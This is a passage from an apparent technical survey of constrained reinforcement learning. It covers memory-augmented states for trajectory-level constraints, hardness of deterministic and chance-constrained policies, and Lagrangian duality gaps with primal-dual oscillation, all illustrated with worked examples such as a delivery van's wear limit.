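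The flag also lets the agent detect that a run has failed. Further violations in that run do not raise the probability of failure, so the best policy may ignore safety for the rest of it. McMahan and Zhu describe the same problem for chance constraints on cost, where an agent that has exceeded its budget has no reason to limit further cost. Controlling what happens after the first failure requires an additional constraint, such as a limit on the expected excess.

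### Specifications for runs that never end

Some requirements, such as "keep returning to the charger forever", concern infinite runs. These are ω-regular specifications, which can be recognised by automata that read infinite sequences. Ikemoto and Ushio note that earlier reinforcement-learning methods for linear temporal logic pair such an automaton's state with the environment's state, as in the finite case.

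Rewards are harder to define, because no finite part of the run shows whether the agent will keep returning. There is no final step at which to give a terminal reward, and a discounted reward for each visit can favour the wrong policy. With a reward of 1 per visit and a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that visits the charger at steps 0 and 1 and then breaks down gets a total of 1.9, while a robot that visits every 100 steps forever, starting at step 100, gets less than 0.0001.

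If the transition probabilities are known and there are finitely many states, linear programming avoids this problem. Suppose the automaton accepts a run if it passes through certain marked states infinitely often. With probability one, every run in the product eventually stays within a group of states among which the agent can keep moving forever. Such a group is good if it contains a marked state. The highest probability of satisfying the specification is then the highest probability of reaching a good group, which a linear program can compute. Further linear constraints can limit the probability of other outcomes. The finite-horizon problem doesn't need this analysis of long-run behaviour, since the automaton's state at step $H$ determines the score.

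### Sliding windows and their shortcuts

Signal temporal logic often needs a record of recent readings. Ikemoto and Ushio formalise this as a τ-CMDP, where τ is their symbol for the number of readings the agent keeps. To avoid confusion with trajectories, call that number $m$. The state is

$$z_k = (x_{k-m+1}, \ldots, x_{k-1}, x_k).$$

At each step, the window drops its oldest reading and appends the new one. At the start of a run, it contains $m$ copies of the first reading.

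The formula determines $m$. A condition's horizon is the number of steps ahead needed to check it, which is 0 for a condition on a single reading. A time operator that covers steps $a$ to $b$ adds $b$ to the horizon of the condition inside it, and a combination of two conditions has the longer of their horizons. The earlier two-zone example requires a visit to each zone within steps 0 to 3, checked from every starting point between steps 0 and 10. The inner requirement has a horizon of 3, so the window holds 4 readings. The whole formula covers 14 readings, but the agent does not need all of them at once because the formula is satisfied if each of 11 successive windows passes.

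Ikemoto and Ushio give each window its own reward, following earlier work by Aksaray and colleagues. A run satisfies an "always" formula if the worst of its windows passes. They replace this minimum with a smooth approximation,

$$\min(y_1, \ldots, y_n) \approx -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{-\beta y_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if window $i$ passes and 0 if it fails. They then drop the logarithm, which leaves a reward of $-e^{-\beta}$ for each window that passes and $-1$ for each that fails. The constraint requires the expected discounted total to stay above a threshold, which the designer adjusts to make the agent more or less cautious.

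Dropping the logarithm does not change how individual runs rank, but it can change how policies rank when their rewards are averaged over random runs. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the number of failed windows. Suppose one policy fails all 11 windows in 5% of its runs, and another fails a single window in 20% of its runs. The first satisfies the formula in 95% of runs and the second in only 80%, but the first averages 0.55 failed windows per run and the second 0.2, so the second policy gets the higher average reward. Adding a flag that records whether any window has failed would let the constraint limit the probability of failure exactly.

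Four readings with 100 possible values each have 100 million combinations. For continuous readings, the difficulty is the number of inputs to the neural network. If a robot has three state variables and the window covers 100 readings, the network needs 300 inputs.

Ikemoto and Ushio therefore replace the older readings with one number for each sub-formula. This number measures how recently the condition held if it must hold at least once in the window, or how long it has held without interruption if it must hold throughout. In the two-zone example, each zone's number is 1 if the latest reading is in the zone and falls by a quarter for each step since the last visit. With readings of −0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the lower zone's number is $\tfrac14$, so the system must return there at the next step. With readings of −1.5, −2.5, −0.5 and 1.5, it is $\tfrac34$, so the system can wait.

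Each zone needs only five values, including one for "not in this window", so the state has $100 \times 5 \times 5 = 2{,}500$ combinations instead of 100 million. The shorter state is still Markov if every sub-formula's time range extends to the end of the window. It cannot reproduce the robustness score, because it records when the system entered a zone but not how far inside the zone the system was.

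| What the score depends on | Memory | Number of enlarged states |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | total so far | up to $S \times D$ |
| A temporal-logic formula | automaton state | $S \times Q$ |
| Whether the run was ever unsafe | one flag | $2S$ |
| The last $m$ states | sliding window | $S^m$ |
| When each of $k$ conditions last held | $k$ timers | $S \times (m+1)^k$ |
| The full history at step $t$ | everything | up to $S^{t+1}A^t$ |

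### Budgets for branches that have not happened

Accumulated cost is not always the right memory to add to the state. Suppose the van's average wear may be at most 1.5 and the company requires a deterministic policy. The driver goes fast at the first step, which causes average wear of 1. Going fast again after only one of the two gauge readings adds $\tfrac12$, which reaches the limit exactly, while going fast after both adds 1 and exceeds it. A driver who sees wear of 2 cannot tell from the gauge whether going fast is allowed, because that depends on what the policy would have done if the gauge had read 0.

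This difficulty does not arise when the policy may randomise and all the limits are on averages, because a linear program covers every branch at once. But randomising may be undesirable. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Almost-sure and chance constraints remain hard even for randomised policies, and a designer may want to combine them with limits on averages.

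McMahan's 2025 paper handles all these cases by adding a budget for future cost to the state. In state $s$ with budget $b$, the agent chooses an action and also assigns a budget $b_{s'}$ to each possible next state. For an expectation constraint, the choice must satisfy

$$c_t(s, a) + \sum_{s'} p_t(s' \mid s, a)\, b_{s'} \le b.$$

The run then moves to one of the next states and continues with that state's budget. The first budget is the original limit $d$, and the last must be at least 0. If the agent obeys this rule at every step, the expected total cost cannot exceed $d$. The limit on whole runs is therefore replaced by a rule about which actions and budgets are allowed at each step.

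When costs are random, the agent assigns a budget to each combination of next state and observed cost. For the van, going fast uses 1 of the initial budget of 1.5, so the budgets after the two gauge readings may average at most 0.5. Another fast step requires a budget of 1, so the driver can assign 1 to one reading and 0 to the other. Either assignment earns 5. If the limit were 1.2, the average remaining budget would be 0.2, too little for another deterministic fast step after either reading. The best deterministic policy would then earn 4, and a randomised one could earn 4.4.

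The same construction works for other constraints, with a different rule for combining budgets. Under an almost-sure limit, the action's cost plus the largest budget among the possible next states must be at most $b$. For a chance constraint, the agent first includes the accumulated cost in the state, and the budget becomes the allowed probability of failure.

The driver needs none of the van's 10% allowance when the gauge reads 0, because going fast is then safe. The other branch occurs half the time, so its allowance can be 20%. Going fast there exceeds the limit half the time, so a deterministic driver must go slow, while a randomised one can go fast with probability 0.4, as before. When there are several constraints, each has its own allowance. Some algorithms instead append the Lagrange multiplier, the current weight on violating a constraint, to the state.

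### The knapsack inside one update

The reduction gives an exact answer, but it can be extremely slow. If the algorithm considers every expected future cost that some deterministic policy could produce, the number of budgets can be enormous. With two states, two actions and ten steps, McMahan's upper bound on that number is $2^{1023}$.

Even with few possible budgets, a single step of backward induction is hard. For each action, the algorithm must divide the available budget among the next states to maximise their expected value. Suppose three next states are equally likely and their average budget can be at most 3, so their budgets can total at most 9. Each state earns nothing with a budget of 0. The first earns 4 with a budget of 3, the second earns 5 with a budget of 4, and the third earns 7 with a budget of 5.

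This is the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Funding the second and third states is best, since it uses all 9 units and earns $5 + 7 = 12$, or 4 on average. Funding the states with the best return per unit first would select the third and first, which earn only 11 and leave one unit unused. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such update in polynomial time.

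McMahan adapts a standard approximation for knapsack problems. The algorithm processes the next states one at a time and records how much budget it has allocated so far. After each state, it rounds this amount up to a multiple of a small unit $\ell$. Different allocations often round to the same amount, and the algorithm needs to keep only the best allocation for each rounded amount. It also rounds the budgets to multiples of $\ell$. It allows each update to exceed its budget by $\ell(S+1)$ so that the rounding doesn't rule out feasible choices.

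These allowances add up over both the next states and the steps of the run. Including the initial rounding, the final excess is at most $\ell(1 + (S+1)H)$, so setting

$$\ell = \frac{\epsilon}{1 + (S+1)H}$$

keeps it within $\epsilon$. With 10 states and 20 steps, the unit is $\epsilon/221$. Since every feasible policy remains available, the result earns at least as much as the best policy that meets the exact limits.

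With $M$ constraints, McMahan bounds the running time by a constant times

$$H^{6M+1}\, S^{4M+2}\, A \left(\frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}\right)^{3M},$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of costs in a single step. This is polynomial if $M$ is fixed and the costs are not too large. It is still a large number. With one constraint, 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the bound is about $5 \times 10^{15}$ even if $\epsilon$ is as large as $\Delta$. A chance constraint makes it larger because $S$ must then count states enlarged with accumulated cost. The theorem settles which problems have polynomial-time approximations, but it does not provide a practical method for large ones.

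McMahan's 2024 algorithm makes the opposite compromise. It adds a required reward $v$ to the state instead of a cost budget, and the agent assigns required rewards to the next states so that

$$r_t(s, a) + \sum_{s'} p_t(s' \mid s, a)\, v_{s'} \ge v.$$

The 2024 algorithm finds the lowest-cost policy for each required reward, then selects the highest reward whose cost is within the limit. It rounds rewards rather than costs, so the policy stays within the limit, but its reward may be slightly below the best possible. When the van's almost-sure limit is 1.99, the algorithm must keep the driver slow throughout, while the 2025 algorithm may return the policy that reads the gauge and slightly exceeds the limit. The 2024 algorithm works only for deterministic policies with a single expectation, almost-sure or anytime constraint.

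### Which problems are hard

Finding the best policy can be hard even when finding a feasible one is easy. The following table combines results that McMahan and Zhu proved with earlier results reported by them and by McMahan alone. The constraints limit total cost and must be satisfied exactly.

| Constraints | Allowed policies | Finding the best policy | Finding any feasible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
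| Any number of expectation constraints | randomised | polynomial | polynomial |
| One expectation constraint | deterministic | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Two or more expectation constraints | deterministic | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| One almost-sure or anytime constraint | deterministic or randomised | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Two or more almost-sure or anytime constraints | deterministic or randomised | NP-hard | NP-hard |
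| One chance constraint | deterministic or randomised | NP-hard | NP-hard |

With a single expectation, almost-sure or anytime constraint, an algorithm can ignore the reward and use backward induction to minimise the average or worst-case cost. The resulting policy is feasible if the minimum is within the limit; otherwise, no feasible policy exists.

McMahan and Zhu show that finding the best policy is hard by turning a knapsack problem into a decision process with one state. At each step, the agent accepts or rejects one item. Accepting an item earns its value and incurs a cost equal to its weight, so the best policy within the cost limit solves the knapsack problem. The environment is not random, so a deterministic policy has the same average and worst-case cost, and the argument also covers deterministic policies with an expectation constraint. A randomised policy with an expectation constraint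 can accept an item with probability one half, which makes the problem easy.

With two constraints, even finding a feasible policy can be hard. Suppose an agent must add each number in a list of whole numbers to either a left or a right total, and neither total may exceed half the sum of the list. A feasible policy must then split the list into two groups with equal sums. For 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, one solution is $3 + 2$ and $1 + 1 + 2 + 1$, but no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time. This also rules out efficient approximations that guarantee exact feasibility and sacrifice only reward, because they would still have to find a feasible policy.

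These hardness results describe the worst case, since the knapsack and equal-split problems become hard only when the numbers are very large or precise. Dynamic programming over accumulated cost is fast if there are few distinct totals and the number of constraints is fixed.

A growing number of constraints is a more serious obstacle. McMahan uses one constraint per city to require that a route visit every city exactly once. Finding such a route is NP-hard even though every cost is 0 or 1, and it remains NP-hard if the constraints may be exceeded slightly. The polynomial-time guarantee for approximate solutions therefore requires a fixed number of constraints.

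### Learned memory

All these constructions require a designer who knows what to remember. When nobody does, a recurrent neural network can learn its own summary. It keeps a list of numbers and updates them at each step:

$$z_{t+1} = u_\theta(z_t, s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where training adjusts the parameters $\theta$. The policy then chooses actions from $s_t$ and $z_t$. This meets the first condition for a summary by design, but nothing ensures that it meets the second. Training may give nearly the same $z$ to two histories that require different actions, especially if the difference rarely affected the reward in the training runs. Backward induction over the learned pairs is then no longer guaranteed to find the best policy, and a policy that looks feasible on those pairs may not be.

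Suppose a learned memory records a wear of 2 as 0 in 1% of the cases where wear is 2. The driver then drives fast when only driving slowly is safe, and total wear exceeds 2 in $\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac12 = 0.25\%$ of runs. This easily satisfies a 10% chance constraint but violates an almost-sure one.

Small errors can also accumulate over long runs. Consider a memory that should add up costs but loses 1% of its total at each step. If every step costs 1 and the budget is 80, the agent reaches the budget at step 80, but its memory shows only about 55 then and does not reach 80 until about step 160. If all the training runs had 20 steps, the error would have stayed below 2, and the designer might not have noticed it.

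McMahan suggests also using a learned function to choose the budgets for the next states in problems too large for a table. In a test on knapsack problems, this method was the fastest of the three McMahan compared, but it violated the budget most. The rounding algorithm almost always stayed within the budget, and a textbook knapsack algorithm always did.

A designer can avoid some of these errors by computing the known parts of the memory exactly. A program can add up costs or follow an automaton, while a neural network learns only what the designer cannot specify. A learned score can sometimes provide an exact memory too. If the score comes from a recurrent classifier that reads a run one step at a time, the classifier's internal state meets both conditions, because the network updates it at each step and computes the final score from it. The policy can use that internal state as $z_t$ without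 losing any information that affects the score. But the internal state is a vector of real numbers with far too many possible values for a table, so the algorithm must approximate action values, and the guarantees of exact dynamic programming no longer apply.

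## Pricing violations: Lagrange multipliers and duality

Adding memory to the state lets an algorithm treat a trajectory function as a sum, but the limit on that sum remains. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a single score and have no way to enforce a separate limit, so designers often replace the limit with a penalty, subtracted from the score for each unit of violation. They then look for a penalty size that makes the limit hold.

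### The Lagrangian

Suppose the problem is to maximise $E^\pi[F(\tau)]$ while keeping each $E^\pi[G_i(\tau)]$ within a limit $d_i$. The Lagrangian combines the reward and the charges:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = E^\pi[F(\tau)] - \sum_{i=1}^{M} \lambda_i \big( E^\pi[G_i(\tau)] - d_i \big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

Each penalty weight $\lambda_i$ is a Lagrange multiplier. Once the weights are fixed, the agent has an unconstrained problem with the single trajectory function $F - \sum_i \lambda_i G_i$. The best value it can reach is the dual function, $D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda)$.

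A feasible policy's net penalty is never positive, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as its reward. $D(\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on the best constrained reward for every $\lambda \ge 0$. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that minimize this bound, and the duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best constrained reward.

Take the van with a 10% chance constraint, where $G$ is 1 if total wear exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise. The driver who reads the gauge earns 5 and never exceeds the limit. The driver who always goes fast earns 6 and exceeds it in a quarter of runs. At every price, one of these two has the highest Lagrangian, so

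$$D(\lambda) = \max\{5 + 0.1\lambda,\; 6 - 0.15\lambda\}.$$

The first term increases with $\lambda$ and the second decreases, and both equal 5.4 at $\lambda = 4$. The best reward under the constraint is also 5.4, so there is no duality gap.

The multiplier also measures how fast the best reward rises as the constraint is loosened. If the allowed chance of excess wear is $\delta$, the best reward is $5 + 4\delta$ for $\delta$ up to 0.25, so each extra percentage point adds 0.04.

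The agent still needs memory when a price replaces the constraint. At a price of 5, for example, the driver must still read the gauge to know when a second fast step is risky. If the exact score requires an agent to distinguish exponentially many cost totals, calculating $D(\lambda)$ involves the same difficulty.

### Why memory closes the gap

Suppose an agent draws one of two history-dependent policies before each run, $\pi^1$ with probability $\theta$ and $\pi^2$ otherwise, and follows it to the end. Its trajectory distribution is then the mixture $\theta P^{\pi^1} + (1-\theta) P^{\pi^2}$.

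A single history-dependent policy can produce the same distribution without the initial draw. Let $w^i(h_t)$ be the product of the probabilities that $\pi^i$ gives to the actions taken so far. The policy is

$$\bar\pi_t(a \mid h_t) = \frac{\theta\, w^1(h_t)\,\pi^1_t(a \mid h_t) + (1-\theta)\, w^2(h_t)\,\pi^2_t(a \mid h_t)}{\theta\, w^1(h_t) + (1-\theta)\, w^2(h_t)}.$$

The formula uses Bayes' rule to weight each policy by the probability that the draw would have selected it, given the actions so far. The numerator at each step is the denominator at the next, so the product over a complete run simplifies to $\theta w^1 + (1-\theta) w^2$. Multiplying this by the environment's probabilities gives the mixture.

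The trajectory distributions that history-dependent policies can produce therefore form a convex set, meaning that every mixture of these distributions is also in the set. Control theorists call them strategic measures, as in *Primal-dual programs for the constrained optimal impulse control* (2025). Both $E^\pi[F(\tau)]$ and $E^\pi[G(\tau)]$ are linear on this set, however complicated $F$ and $G$ are, because each is a sum over trajectories of probability times score.

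With finitely many states and actions, the constrained problem is a linear program. Its variables are the products $w(h_t, a)$, one for each history and next action. They must be non-negative, the variables for the first action must sum to 1 in each starting state, and those for each later history must sum to the variable that led to it. The probability of a run is its last variable times the environment's probabilities. If this linear program has a feasible solution, it has no duality gap and optimal multipliers exist.

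Chance and almost-sure constraints fit this program because they limit the average of an indicator. An almost-sure limit on the van's wear requires the probability that wear exceeds 2 to be at most zero. The dual still works even though no policy can push this probability below zero, and its value is 5 at any multiplier of 4 or more. Anytime constraints add one linear limit for each step.

The program has a variable for every possible history, so it is mainly useful as a proof. To compute a solution, a designer would use a smaller memory of the kind described in the previous section.

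For continuous states and actions, Preciado (2026) proves in *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* that there is no duality gap if the dynamics are deterministic, the sets of states and actions are compact, the trajectory functions are continuous and the problem is feasible. If some policy also satisfies every constraint strictly, which is known as Slater's condition, then optimal multipliers exist. Without that condition, they may not exist. For example, suppose an agent picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1, earns $x$ and incurs a cost of $x^2$, and the average cost may not exceed zero. Only $x = 0$ is feasible, so the optimal value is zero. At a price $\lambda$ of at least one half, the agent would pick $x = 1/(2\lambda)$, so the dual function is $1/(4\lambda)$. This approaches zero as $\lambda$ rises but doesn't reach it at any finite $\lambda$, so there is no optimal multiplier.

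### The standard result for sums

The best-known theorem of this kind concerns ordinary constrained decision processes. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that there is no gap for memoryless policies and discounted sums of rewards over an infinite horizon, if the rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Preciado describes duality for constrained decision processes as classical, but the 2019 paper gave a theoretical basis to learning algorithms that already used multipliers.

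The result is not obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy. Averaging two policies' action probabilities in each state generally does not produce a policy whose reward is the average of theirs. Paternain and colleagues avoid this difficulty by studying how the best reward changes with the limits. Let $P(\xi)$ be the best reward when each limit is tightened by the corresponding amount in $\xi$. If $P$ is concave and Slater's condition holds, there is no duality gap, by a standard theorem.

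The proof that $P$ is concave takes the best policies for two settings of the limits and averages their discounted visit frequencies. Some memoryless policy has these average frequencies. Since rewards are linear in the frequencies, this policy earns the average of the two rewards and meets the average of the two sets of limits. $P$ at the midpoint is therefore at least the average of its values at the two settings. A finite-horizon version can use the matching argument from the background section. *Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes with Finite-horizon Expected Total Cost Criteria* (2014) uses a continuous-time form of that argument to write the constrained problem as a linear program.

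Neural networks can represent only some policies, which might reopen the duality gap. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is limited if the network can approximate every policy closely. If the network's action probabilities in each state differ from the target policy's by at most $\epsilon$ in total, the visit frequencies differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.001 in the action probabilities can become an error of up to 0.1 in the visit frequencies.

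The proof requires visit frequencies to determine the scores, which they don't for a general trajectory function. Preciado shows that once the distribution of states and actions at each step is fixed, the expected value of a continuous trajectory function can lie anywhere in some interval. If the function is a sum over steps, the interval is a single point. In the same-direction task, an agent that goes left half the time at each step may choose matching actions with any probability from 0 to 1, depending on how it uses its memory.

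### A gap for agents without memory

To see the gap, suppose the agent must maximise the probability that its two actions match, while going left first with probability at most 0.6 and right first with probability at most 0.6. An agent with memory can choose its first action by flipping a fair coin and then repeat that action, which satisfies both limits and makes the actions match every time.

A memoryless agent goes left with probability $p$ at the first step and $q$ at the second. Its chance of matching is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, and $p$ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Setting $p = 0.6$ and $q = 1$ gives the highest possible chance, 0.6.

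Now put a price $\lambda_1$ on going left first and $\lambda_2$ on going right first. The Lagrangian is linear in $p$ for fixed $q$ and linear in $q$ for fixed $p$, so some deterministic policy maximises it. Always going left and always going right have the values

$$1 - 0.4\lambda_1 + 0.6\lambda_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + 0.6\lambda_1 - 0.4\lambda_2.$$

Their average is $1 + 0.1(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, so at least one of them is 1 or more for any nonnegative multipliers. When both multipliers are zero, the dual function equals 1. The memoryless agent's dual value is therefore 1, although its best feasible policy scores 0.6. An agent with memory has the same dual value, and its best feasible policy achieves it.

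The dual values agree because the Lagrangian of a mixture is the average of its members' Lagrangians. Adding mixtures to a class of policies therefore never raises the Lagrangian's maximum, so the dual value is the best constrained score the class could reach if the agent could draw a policy before each run. The gap of 0.4 arises because the memoryless agent cannot remember which policy it drew. Adding the previous action to the state closes the gap.

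Restricting the policy class does not always create a duality gap. For the memoryless van driver, the best reward under the 10% constraint and the dual value are both 4.8, with a multiplier of 8. There is a gap for deterministic policies with memory, where the best feasible policy earns 5 but the dual value is still 5.4.

Deterministic policies can escape this problem if the environment provides enough randomness. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proves that discounted problems have no duality gap for deterministic policies if no single state ever has positive probability and some policy satisfies the constraint strictly. The policy can then use the randomness in the state instead of choosing actions at random. If the van's state also included the exact air temperature, a driver who saw wear of 2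 could go fast only on the warmest 40% of days. That rule is deterministic, but if temperature has no effect on wear, it has the same average reward and risk as a 40% chance of going fast.

### Limits that are not linear

The convexity argument also needs the constrained quantity to be linear in the trajectory distribution, and CVaR is not. Suppose one policy costs 0 in 90% of runs and 10 in the rest, while another always costs 2. Over the worst half of runs, the first has an average cost of $(0.1 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0)/0.5 = 2$, and so does the second. If a fair coin decides which policy to follow, 5% of runs cost 10 and half cost 2. The worst half then averages

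$$\frac{0.05 \times 10 + 0.45 \times 2}{0.5} = 2.8.$$

Both policies meet a CVaR limit of 2, but their mixture does not. One policy has many zero-cost runs in its worst half, and the other has no expensive runs. In the mixture, runs that cost 2 replace the zero-cost runs in the worst half, which raises its average cost above 2.

A duality gap can arise even when the agent has memory. Suppose one option has reward 0 and cost 0, another has reward 1 and cost 10, and the average cost over the worst half of trajectories must be at most 5. If the agent takes the second option with probability $p$, this average is $20p$ for $p$ up to one half and 10 after that. The best feasible reward is therefore 0.25, at $p = 0.25$. But for any multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrangian is highest at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, so the dual function is $\max\{5\lambda, 1 - 5\lambda\}$. Its minimum is 0.5, twice the best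 feasible reward.

The general formula for CVaR offers a way out. A policy satisfies the limit if at least one threshold $\eta$ makes

$$\eta + \frac{1}{q}\,E^\pi\big[(G(\tau) - \eta)_+\big] \le d.$$

For any fixed $\eta$, this is an ordinary limit on an expectation, and the linear program has no duality gap. With $\eta = 0$, the constraint in the last problem becomes $20p \le 5$, and a multiplier of 0.05 gives a dual value of 0.25. A designer can therefore solve one linear program for each candidate $\eta$ and keep the best answer. In a finite problem, it is enough to try the possible values of $G$. The mixture in the first example fails because its first policy satisfies the limit only at $\eta = 0$ and its second only at $\eta = 2$.

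Variance has the same defect. A policy whose cost is always 0 and one whose cost is always 2 both have zero variance, but choosing between them by a fair coin flip gives a variance of 1. The theorem therefore also does not cover constraints that combine the mean with the variance, such as the one Tangri and Calliess use.

### The right price and the wrong policy

When the duality gap is zero, solving the dual problem gives the best constrained reward, but not necessarily a policy that achieves it. At any multiplier below 4, the van driver's best policy is to go fast twice, which exceeds the wear limit in 25% of runs. Above 4, the best policy is to obey the gauge, which is feasible but earns only 5. At exactly 4, the two policies and all mixtures of them tie, so an algorithm that maximises the Lagrangian may return any of them, including infeasible ones. The best feasible policy is the mixture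 that goes fast twice with probability 0.4 and otherwise obeys the gauge, which uses the whole 10% allowance and earns 5.4.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is common. Every optimal constrained policy maximises the Lagrangian at the right multipliers, but other policies may maximise it too. Whenever the constrained problem requires randomisation, there is a tie at these multipliers, because some deterministic policy always maximises the Lagrangian too.

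In their example, a robot moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it may stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem. If the multiplier on each site's constraint is below 1, the robot does best by returning to base at every opportunity, and nothing makes it divide its visits evenly between the sites. If one multiplier is above 1 and higher than the other, the robot does best by staying at that site forever. When both multipliers equal 1, which are their optimal values, every policy has the same value, so the multipliers can't be used to choose a policy.

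An algorithm that learns the price runs into the same problem. The usual method raises the multiplier after a violation and lowers it otherwise. For the van, with a step size of 1,

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + v_k - 0.1\},$$

where $v_k$ is the probability that the current policy exceeds the wear limit. If the multiplier starts at 3.92, the best policy is to go fast twice, and the multiplier rises to 4.07. The driver then obeys the gauge, and it falls to 3.97. It continues to 4.12, 4.02 and back to 3.92, and the cycle repeats.

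In each cycle of five updates, the driver goes fast twice under two of the policies and obeys the gauge under the other three. The average reward is 5.4 and the average chance of excess wear is exactly 10%, but none of the five policies has those values. If training stops at an arbitrary point, the final policy has a 40% chance of being infeasible. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) object that many convergence guarantees apply only to averages over past policies, which hide such oscillations.

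Practical algorithms usually improve the policy gradually instead of solving for the best one at each multiplier value, which makes the swings larger. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran such a method on the monitoring task, one multiplier passed 1 and kept rising for about 8,000 updates before the policy switched.

### Mixtures of past policies

The simplest remedy is to use the average that the theory describes, by keeping the policies from training and drawing one at random before each run. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) builds an algorithm around such mixtures. Each round, the algorithm finds the best policy for the current Lagrange multipliers, adds it to the mixture, and updates the multipliers with a method whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed multipliers.

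To decide when to stop, the algorithm computes the highest Lagrangian that any policy can reach at the average multiplier, and the lowest Lagrangian that any multiplier can give the current mixture. The best constrained reward lies between the two. After one cycle in the van example, the average multiplier is 4.02 and the highest Lagrangian is 5.402. The mixture meets the limit exactly, so its Lagrangian is 5.4 at every multiplier. Its reward is therefore within 0.002 of the best constrained reward.

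For trajectory functions, the agent must draw a policy once per run. Averaging the action probabilities of "always left" and "always right" instead gives the earlier coin-flipping policy, which matches only half the time. For sums, the construction in the background section turns a mixture into a memoryless policy. For other trajectory functions, the agent needs the history-based weights in the formula for $\bar\pi$.

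Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging the parameters of several neural networks does not average the policies they represent, and that storing every network from training is impractical. But a good mixture may need only a few of them. The linear program always has an optimal solution that mixes at most $M + 1$ deterministic policies (two for the van), where $M$ is the number of constraints.

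### Making the last policy good

Another remedy changes the Lagrangian so that the best policy varies smoothly with the price. Ding and colleagues add two terms:

$$L_\kappa(\pi, \lambda) = L(\pi, \lambda) + \kappa\left(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac12 \lambda^2\right).$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ measures how random the policy's actions are, so the new objective favours randomised policies, and the squared term discourages large multipliers. The weight $\kappa$ is small. The modified problem has a single solution rather than several tied ones, and the policy and the multiplier both approach it when the algorithm updates them at every step.

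In the van example, the only decision in doubt is whether to go fast after wear of 2. With $\kappa = 0.001$, the preferred probability of going fast falls from about 0.9 to about 0.1 as the price rises from 3.996 to 4.004, instead of jumping from 1 to 0 at a price of 4. The solution has a price of about 4 and a probability of about 0.416, so 10.4% of runs exceed the wear limit instead of 10%. The designer can correct this bias by aiming for 9.6%. Ding and colleagues likewise prove that a slightly stricter constraint can remove the violation once training has run long enough.

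The multiplier must settle within a very narrow range, so the updates have to be small. The method is guaranteed to produce a final policy whose reward and constraint are both within $\epsilon$ of their targets after a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon^6$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore multiplies the bound by at least 64. A second method in the same paper leaves the Lagrangian unchanged but uses "optimistic" updates, which extrapolate from earlier gradients to damp the oscillation. Its error shrinks by a constant factor at each update, although the factor depends on the problem and may be close to 1.

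These guarantees cover discounted sums, so a designer who wants to use a function of the whole trajectory must first add the necessary memory to the state. Rozada and colleagues extend the regularised approach to deterministic policies with continuous actions by penalising large actions instead of rewarding randomness. Their proof assumes that the modified action values are concave in the action, which is a strong condition for most tasks.

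### Keeping the multiplier after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the oscillation and use it. They add the multiplier $\lambda$ to the state and train a policy $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$ that performs well for every value of $\lambda$. After training, the agent keeps updating $\lambda$ from what it observes in operation, and its behavior changes with $\lambda$.

Suppose a van driver uses this method with a step size of 1 and a starting price of zero, and stays within the wear limit by obeying the gauge whenever the price is at least 4. The price rises by 0.9 after each delivery that exceeds the limit and falls by 0.1 after any other, but never goes below zero. Since it can rise only when it is below 4, it always stays below 4.9. After $K$ deliveries, the number over the limit is therefore at most $0.1K + 4.9$.

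At most 104 of the first 1,000 deliveries exceed the limit, which is close to the 10% allowance, but as many as five of the first ten could. The early deliveries are also the riskiest, because the driver starts at a price of zero and goes fast twice on every delivery until the price reaches 4.

The driver needs both the wear gauge and the multiplier. The gauge provides the memory that a trajectory function needs. It resets with each delivery and shows the driver what is safe today. The multiplier is a memory of past violations that carries over between deliveries and records how much of the allowance earlier ones have used.

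Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, in a single infinite run, the long-run averages satisfy the constraints with probability one if Slater's condition holds, the rewards are bounded and the agent's estimates of them are unbiased. The expected long-run reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. A smaller step reduces this maximum shortfall but makes the multipliers adjust more slowly to violations. The theorem does not bound the violations in any particular stretch of $H$ steps.

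### Uncertain dynamics

All these arguments assume one fixed set of transition probabilities. Robust problems require the policy to meet its limits under the worst transition probabilities in some range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that in these problems a duality gap can exist over memoryless policies even when every score is a discounted sum.

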